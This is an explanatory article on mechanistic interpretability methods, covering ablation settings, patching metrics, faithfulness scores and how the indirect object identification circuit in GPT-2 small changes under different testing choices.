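# How the choice of ablation, patching metric and search method changed conclusions about neural network circuits

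## How activations are replaced, and which choices a researcher makes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network through the calculations inside it. In much of this work, a researcher picks a narrow behaviour of a language model, runs the model on a prompt that shows the behaviour, replaces one of the intermediate results (an activation) with another value, and looks at how the output changes. If the behaviour breaks, the part of the model that produced the activation presumably had a role in it. By testing models part by part, researchers have listed the parts responsible for particular behaviours. They call such a list, often together with the connections between its members, a circuit.

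The procedure leaves many choices to the researcher, most importantly what to replace the original activation with and how to measure the change in output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two matched on every setting. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers still often don't state which choices they made.

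### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many later studies describe the next steps in the terms used by *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's vector. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its result back. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the contents of each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function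 turns these scores into probabilities. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head's direct contribution to a logit is also one term in a sum, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. This is why researchers can say that a head adds 0.5 to the logit for "Mary". But later layers also take the head's output as input. If a researcher replaces the output of an early head, every later component may compute something different, and the change in the logit combines the head's direct effect with its indirect effects through those components.

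A component is any part of the model that allows this kind of intervention, from a whole layer to a single neuron. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges. They defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

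### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, the clean prompt can be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the procedure as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.

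Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 2.1 of the 7-unit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, or 30 per cent, which would be a large effect for a single head. Repeating the patched run for every head shows how much of the difference each one recovers.

Such a map shows only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines which components a researcher can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that register the language. Neither experiment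 would detect a component that responds to any statement about a location.

### The six settings of an ablation

Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information it carries. Miller and colleagues use six settings to describe any ablation of a transformer circuit.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | layers; attention heads and MLP layers; neurons; learned features or directions |
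| Kind of component | node; edge; branch |
| Replacement value | zero; mean; resample; Gaussian noise |
| Token positions | all positions; only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | destroy the clean signal; restore the clean signal |
| Set | the circuit; everything outside the circuit |

The size of the components a researcher chooses can change how task-specific a circuit appears and how much it varies between prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first using attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, then using single neurons. With heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but the neurons they contained varied far more from prompt to prompt.

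Node ablation replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Edge ablation replaces it for one specified reader and leaves the original in place for the others. A component A might influence the output only through B, or it might also act on the output directly while B reads A and boosts the result. Node ablation of A disturbs the output in both cases, so a researcher must cut the edge from A to the output to tell whether the direct route exists. Branch ablation isolates complete routes from input to output, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so few researchers can use it.

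Miller and colleagues give firm advice on two of these settings. They recommend testing a circuit with edge ablation if it is described as a set of edges, and at specific token positions if the description names positions. For most of the other settings, they think there is often no clearly correct choice.

Researchers have more options for the replacement value than for any other setting. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head passes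 on a name at all. Resample ablation uses the activation's value on another prompt, either a random one or a matched corrupted prompt.

Researchers can corrupt a run without a corrupted prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens. They then restore clean activations in the usual way. Zhang and Nanda set the spread of the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. They suspected that the noise pushes the model into internal states that ordinary text does not produce, and recommended swapping tokens instead wherever a suitable swap exists.

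### Destroying a signal and restoring it

Researchers can patch in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt, to test whether the behaviour needs the patched component. The name does not refer to Gaussian noise. Denoising inserts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether the component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

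The two tests can disagree, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words. Destroying the signal at either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both count as necessary. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its stored activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still receives a random word where "Peace" should be, so a researcher who only restored signals would miss the head.

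When parts are redundant, by contrast, ablation can miss components that restoration finds. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, ablating one hardly changes the output because the other still works, whereas restoring either one recovers the answer. Real models contain such backups, so a null result from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head does nothing.

Removing a large enough piece of any network does some damage, so a drop in performance is not conclusive either. Li and Subramani therefore compared ablating each circuit with ablating a random set of components that had the same number of heads and MLP layers. They defined necessity as accuracy after the random ablation minus accuracy after the circuit ablation, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90 per cent for the intact model, 80 per cent after the random ablation and 20 per cent after the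 circuit ablation, necessity is 0.67. They used zero ablation and reported that their conclusions also held with mean ablation.

A researcher can test a whole circuit in four ways, by ablating or restoring either the circuit or everything outside it. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit should bring performance back, and restoring everything else should leave the model failing. Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit are both judged against the full model's performance, but Miller and colleagues point out that the two tests are not interchangeable. When a researcher restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, the clean signal can travel on from them through connections outside the circuit. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit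 blocks those connections.

### A worked example with two heads

The choice of replacement value can change how components rank in importance. For example, suppose two heads affect the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Head A adds a constant 1.5 on every prompt, plus a signal of 0.5 when the answer is "Mary" and −0.5 when it is "John". Head B has no constant, and its signal is 0.9 for "Mary" and −0.9 for "John". The answer to the prompt under study is "Mary", and the reference set contains equal numbers of "Mary" and "John" prompts.

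| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution on the prompt | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Contribution on the opposite prompt | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Average over the reference set | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cost of zero ablation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Cost of mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of resampling from the opposite prompt | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Zero ablation makes head A look more than twice as important as head B, while mean ablation and resampling make B look 1.8 times as important as A. All six measured effects are correct, and they differ because each method subtracts something different from the same contribution. Zero ablation measures how much the output depends on everything the head contributes, including its constant part. Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on the part of the head's contribution that varies across the reference set. Resampling from the opposite prompt measures how far the output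 moves when the head carries the information for the other answer. This removes the signal and inserts its reverse, so the effects here are exactly double those of mean ablation. With random draws from the balanced set, half the draws have no effect and half have the full effect, so the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the same as under mean ablation. That equality depends on the heads' contributions simply adding up, which isn't guaranteed in real networks.

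The reference set matters as much as the decision to average. If the set held only prompts with the answer "Mary", the average would be 2.0 for A and 0.9 for B, and mean-ablating either head would not reduce performance. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem because every IOI prompt repeats a name. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to work out, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

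*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the general point for a simplified one-block model where several parts add up to a score that selects the answer. Patching a part changes the score in proportion to the difference between the part's values on the two inputs, while deleting it changes the score in proportion to its value on the one input. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other. In the two-head example, deletion lowers the score more than patching does for A (2.0 against 1.0) and less for B (0.9 against 1.8).

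Li and Janson (2024) found something similar in a real model, GPT-2 small. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, they ranked its attention heads and MLP layers by how much removing each one hurt performance on the IOI task. They compared these rankings with the one they obtained using matched prompts, in which random names replaced the original ones. The correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling from random IOI prompts, and only 0.590 for zero ablation.

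Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the prompt, but it can also "spoof" later components, either by giving them information from a different prompt or by conflicting with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output on every prompt with a single constant, trained to keep the model's output as close as possible to that of the intact model. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent of the damage caused by zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of that caused by mean ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage under zero and mean ablation to spoofing. This attribution follows from their definition of importance as the smallest loss that any replacement independent of the prompt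 can achieve. A researcher who wants to count a component's constant contribution, such as the 1.5 of head A, has no reason to accept that definition.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and ask only how the model picks the right name. On this view, the replacement value is part of the definition of the task, so two circuits found with different values may both be right.

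### Measuring the change in output

Even with all six settings fixed, the researcher has to turn the output into a number. The logit difference, used in the examples so far, is the right answer's score minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Other common measures are the probability of the right answer, accuracy (how often the right answer comes top), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the intervention. In a patching experiment, the KL divergence is calculated by multiplying each token's probability in the clean run by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability in the other run, then adding up the results for all tokens. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

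These measures can make the same model look quite different. On the IOI prompts of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A logit difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating a head that contributes 1.0 of that difference would still leave the right name ahead on a typical prompt, so accuracy would barely change.

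A less obvious defect of probability as a metric is that the same change in a token's logit can have a large or small effect, depending on the token's starting probability. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability p and leaves the other logits alone. The new probability is p·e² ÷ (1 − p + p·e²), where e² is about 7.4. A token at 0.1 per cent rises to 0.7 per cent, one at 50 per cent to 88 per cent, and one at 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The logit difference increases by 2 in all three cases, but the probability rises by 38 percentage points in the second case and by less than one point in the other two.

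Measuring patches by probability is most likely to hide heads that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, with one name swapped for the other, the original answer had an average probability of 3 per cent. At that starting point, a patch that adds 2 to the answer's logit raises its probability by about 16 points, while a patch that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 2.6, because probability cannot fall below zero. Two heads of equal and opposite strength would therefore differ sixfold in measured effect, and the negative one could easily be mistaken for noise.

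The logit difference ignores anything that raises both names equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, since a head that boosts all names does not help to choose between them. Heimersheim and Nanda note a weakness: the logit difference also rises when the wrong name's logit falls, even if the right name's does not rise. In the patching example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −3.5. A patch that broke the model and made all its logits equal would bring the difference to 0, which would look like a 50 per cent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but advise computing several and checking the individual logits. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, so it also picks up changes unrelated to the two names.

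Researchers use the same measures to grade whole circuits. Faithfulness is how closely the output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured it by logit difference, and Miller and colleagues report the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. This score can exceed 100 per cent, for instance when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

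Some later work subtracts a baseline before dividing the circuit's score by the model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score of an empty circuit, in which everything is ablated, from both scores. If the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1, faithfulness drops from 75 to 67 per cent. The baseline itself depends on the replacement value. The paper also measures how often the circuit's top choice among the candidate answers matches the model's, whether or not that choice is correct. Under plain accuracy, a circuit would score higher for answering correctly on a prompt that the model gets wrong.

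The circuit's score, as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 137.5 per cent.

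## The indirect object identification circuit and its score under other ablations

Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022 with a faithfulness score of 87 per cent. Two years later, Miller and colleagues, who call it the most studied circuit in any language model, retested the same circuit, changing one setting of the test at a time. Almost every change altered the score, and the test that best matched the circuit's description gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

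### The algorithm and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random first names, places and objects. An algorithm can solve every prompt by listing the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. They claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm.

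At each token position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the value at its position the head copies into its output. In the table below, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where John is the subject (S) and Mary is the indirect object (IO).

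| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | attend to the token that the previous token heads marked, and pass on the same information |
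| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | mostly take over from the name movers after an ablation |

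The first three classes detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads rule it out, and the name movers output the remaining name. The negative name movers are not part of this algorithm. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which would reduce its training penalty when it picks the wrong name.

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with values from prompts in which they had changed the repeated name, that position, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 if the information about the name is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the model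 favoured "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

### How path patching found the heads

To trace the circuit back from the output one connection at a time, Wang and colleagues had to separate a head's direct effects from its indirect ones. They devised path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one later part of the model (the receiver). It takes four runs:

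1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and store its activations.
2. Do the same for a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output set to its three-name value and every other head held at its original value. The change can now reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Store the input that the receiver gets.
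4. Run the IOI prompt once more, give the receiver the stored input, and let everything after it compute as usual. The change in logit difference is the effect of the path.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They found duplicate token and induction heads by using the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver, and previous token heads by using the keys of the induction heads.

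Wang and colleagues also checked separately what the heads do. On average, the name movers put 59 per cent of their attention on the right name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to some name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They found the backup heads only in a later experiment. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 5 per cent, and a second round of path patching identified the backup heads.

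The MLP layers stayed intact throughout. The model needs them, since ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads, and its score depends on the MLP layers being intact.

### The original score

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. They averaged over three-name prompts separately for each template to preserve the sentence's grammar. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the original value.

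Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three of the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit they published. They preferred the larger circuit because of a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 13-head circuit failed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the 26-head circuit passed. But when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove, they found some that left the 26-head circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the circuit's entire logit difference.

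The completeness test also has problems. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván construct a toy model in which a circuit fails the test but passes after a component is removed, even though failing should mean that the circuit is missing something.

### Changing one setting at a time

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the average score rose to almost 150 per cent. The connections left intact in the original test must, on balance, have reduced the model's preference for the right name.

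Edge ablation doesn't always give the higher score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits from five open Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the circuit's components, not just the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Changing the replacement value had a smaller effect. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues resampled activations from single three-name prompts instead of averaging over 100 of them. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation. Scores were also consistently lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions specified in the circuit's description.

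The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a larger average only removes information. The small number may have been an accident, because the public code for the IOI experiments splits the requested number of prompts between all the templates, and Miller and colleagues think the original code probably did the same.

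The names in the prompts come in two orders. In the example about Mary and John, the right answer is the first name in the sentence, a pattern called ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the pattern is BABA. The circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts, a difference that a single score for both groups doesn't show.

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues also did it the other way, taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging, which gave substantially higher scores. A made-up example with two prompts shows how much the two results can differ.

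| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 7.00 | 0.02 | 3.51 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 5.60 | 0.50 | 3.05 |
| Circuit as a percentage of the model | 80 | 2,500 | 1,290 |

Dividing the averages (3.05 by 3.51) gives 87 per cent, while averaging the percentages gives 1,290 per cent. Almost all of the second figure comes from prompt 2, even though the circuit is closer to the model there (0.48 away) than on prompt 1 (1.40 away). Dividing the averages weights each prompt's percentage by the model's logit difference, so prompts on which the model barely favours either name hardly count. The average of the percentages is more easily distorted by a single prompt, though Miller and colleagues regard it as the more natural measure. A reviewer of the original paper had already raised the issue, and Wang and colleagues replied that the two measures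 must agree because averaging is linear. That argument holds for differences but not for ratios.

Neither average describes single prompts well. With node-level mean ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such outliers can arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero, as on prompt 2, so they don't necessarily mean the circuit is far off. The wide middle range is more of a problem. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case. Some of the variation may depend on the prompt template. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2026 research by Franco and others, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that these circuits fell into recurring families.

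### Scores above 100 per cent

A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. Since the circuit is meant to explain what the full model does, such a score means that it has left something out, not that it is a particularly good circuit.

When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its logit difference rose from 3.10 to 4.07, or about 114 per cent of the full model's. The reduced circuit does better only because it lacks two heads that lower the right name's logit in the full model. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the same reason for scores above 100 per cent and sets exactly 100 per cent as the goal. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads also did better alone than the intact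 model, because the late heads outside it reduce performance on balance.

Researchers who compare circuits of many sizes often summarise the faithfulness scores in one number, and the summaries differ in how they count scores above 100 per cent. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common summaries. One is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where 150 per cent counts as better than 100. The other is the area between that curve and the 100 per cent line, where 150 per cent counts as no better than 50. The paper's own measure caps faithfulness at 100 per cent, so exceeding it doesn't change a circuit's score.

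### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Crossing out repeated names leaves no answer if "Mary" also occurs twice. Wang and colleagues made prompts harder in this way by adding a sentence about the indirect object. This cut GPT-2 small's logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the share of prompts on which it favoured the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Adding a sentence about the subject instead did not have this effect. The results are consistent with a model that relies on detecting repetition, but Wang and colleagues did not run the circuit itself on these prompts.

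Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used prompts that repeat the indirect object. Their DoubleIO prompts mention it twice, with a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Their TripleIO prompts add another sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench."

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
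|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | none added |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

A circuit that carried out the three-step algorithm should have failed on the new prompts. The original circuit succeeded, with a larger logit difference than the full model, because of how the test isolates it. On ordinary prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's only paths through the duplicate token and induction heads start at the second "John". When Nainani and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, they also cut the paths from the second "Mary". The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John", the name it has to exclude.

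In the full model, which has no such help, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second occurrence. They traced it from duplicate token head 3.0 through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to head 8.6. They observed it with mean ablation, but it probably doesn't depend on averaging, because any replacement that removed the second "Mary" from these paths would leave the same single clue.

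When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They only had to add edges from the extra occurrences of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. Adding these edges lowered the circuit's performance on the task, bringing it closer to the model's.

The list of heads thus held up better than the algorithm. GPT-2 small still favours the right name on about 89 per cent of DoubleIO prompts, which an algorithm that removes repeated names cannot explain. Nainani and colleagues partly explain this result by finding that S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model.

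### Whether the scores have to agree

Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A reader commenting on their online summary of the paper went further and argued that every clearly stated question has one correct ablation. In the reader's view, zero ablation suits the question of what it would take to reproduce the behaviour from scratch. Another question is how the circuit performs when the rest of the model carries typical activations for some set of prompts. For that, the reader's ideal is to resample from every prompt in the set and average the outputs. Mean ablation and a single resampled prompt are approximations that need less computation. Miller and colleagues agreed that the ablation should follow from the question, but saw a use for mean ablation because a single resampled prompt biases the model towards one wrong output.

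Another toy model from Niels and Iván supports the reader's argument. Component A solves the task alone, while two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. A circuit made up of A and the +1 component gets different scores under different ablations, and both are correct. It fails under zero ablation because nothing cancels the +1 any more, but it is perfect under resampling because the −1 component has the same output on every prompt.

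The argument works for zero and mean ablation. It also works for nodes and edges, since whether a set of heads is sufficient is a different question from whether a set of connections is. It explains less about the gap between mean ablation and resampling. If both approximate the same ideal, their average results would agree in a model whose output was linear in the ablated activations, so a consistent gap suggests that at least one is a poor approximation.

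Several of the other disagreements arise even when the question stays the same. An average over four prompts is a noisier estimate of the average over a hundred, so a score that depends on the number of prompts partly reflects sampling error. The order of averaging and dividing changes the score without changing any ablation. Scores also vary between single prompts, and between ABBA and BABA prompts, when the ablation and the question are both fixed. S2 hacking is a different kind of failure, because the isolated circuit reached the right answer by a route that the model does not use, and ordinary IOI prompts could not have revealed it.

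The argument also does not justify the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, with particular edges at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues tested the circuit in that form, and this was the test whose median score was well over 100 per cent.

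## Which heads enter the indirect object circuit when the corruption, metric or ablation value changes

All the tests so far started with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues chose by path patching from three-name prompts and measuring the logit difference. Researchers who repeated the search with other choices found different sets of heads.

### One head at a time, with twelve combinations of settings

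Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time. Each patch restored the head's clean output at all token positions in a run on a corrupted prompt, and they averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across all heads.

In the sentence about Mary and John, they first corrupted the second "John", either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding Gaussian noise to its vector. In later runs they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, either by replacing them with unrelated names or by adding noise. They measured the effect of every patch using logit difference, probability and KL divergence.

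| Corrupted token | Method | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | swap | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | swap | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
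| Second "John" | noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First-clause names | replacement | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First-clause names | replacement | probability | 9.9 | none |
| First-clause names | replacement | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| First-clause names | noise | logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
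| First-clause names | noise | probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| First-clause names | noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Every head in the table belongs to the published circuit, so the twelve combinations produced no false positives by that standard. But no combination detected more than 8 of the circuit's 26 heads, and all twelve together detected only 11. Name mover 9.9 appears in ten of the twelve rows, more than any other head.

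A head missing from a row may still have some effect. The cut-off depends on the spread of all the effects, so a few very strong heads can raise it above a moderately strong one. Zhang and Nanda described the lists of heads found by corrupting the second "John" as far from complete, and concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### Why the corrupted token matters most

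Corrupting the first-clause names instead of the second "John" changes the list of heads more than any change of metric does. It drops induction head 5.5 and all the S-inhibition heads, and usually adds all three name movers. According to Zhang and Nanda, this is because changing the second "John" removes the information about which name is repeated, which the S-inhibition heads pass on, whereas changing the first-clause names removes the names themselves, which the name movers copy to the output.

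The S-inhibition heads drop out in the second case because they only affect where the name movers attend. Suppose the corrupted sentence begins "When Alice and Bob went to the store". Restoring an S-inhibition head may direct the name movers' attention back to the position where "Mary" used to be, but that position now contains "Alice", so they will copy "Alice". Only a head whose stored output already contains "Mary" can restore that name.

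When the second "John" is corrupted, restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers, while restoring one name mover brings back only its own contribution. This is probably why name movers 9.6 and 10.0 fall below the cut-off with this corruption.

The previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, could not have entered the circuit in the first six rows. They act at the token after the first "John", and in GPT-2 a token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Changing the second "John" therefore leaves their output at that token the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and copying it from one run to the other does nothing. Their absence from these rows is not evidence against their role in the circuit.

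### Swapping a name and adding noise

After the swap, the input is still a normal IOI sentence, but with a different answer. In clean runs, the name movers put an average of 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name, and they keep this pattern after the swap, with the two names exchanged. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention almost equally, with 26 per cent on "Mary" and 21 per cent on "John".

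To test whether the rest of the circuit still worked, Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-inhibition heads together. After the swap, this recovered 104 per cent of the logit difference gap between the corrupted and clean runs and brought the name movers' attention close to normal. After noise, it recovered only 49 per cent, and the attention stayed abnormal. They suspect that the name movers still receive other noisy information that the restored heads cannot correct.

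Noise also reversed the apparent role of duplicate token head 0.10, which helps with the task on clean prompts. Under noise, restoring the head's clean output worsened performance on all three metrics, although the effect reached the cut-off only for probability and KL divergence. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vector directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model into abnormal states.

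Noise was the only corruption that picked out duplicate token head 3.0, which Wang and colleagues had also found, so not every noise result is an error. The duplicate token heads have the same function as the induction heads, so after a swap, restoring one head may leave the others still signalling the wrong name.

The choice of metric also mattered more with noise than with the swap. All three metrics gave the same five helpful heads with the swap. With noise on the second "John", S-inhibition head 8.10 and name mover 9.9 passed the cut-off only when the metric was logit difference.

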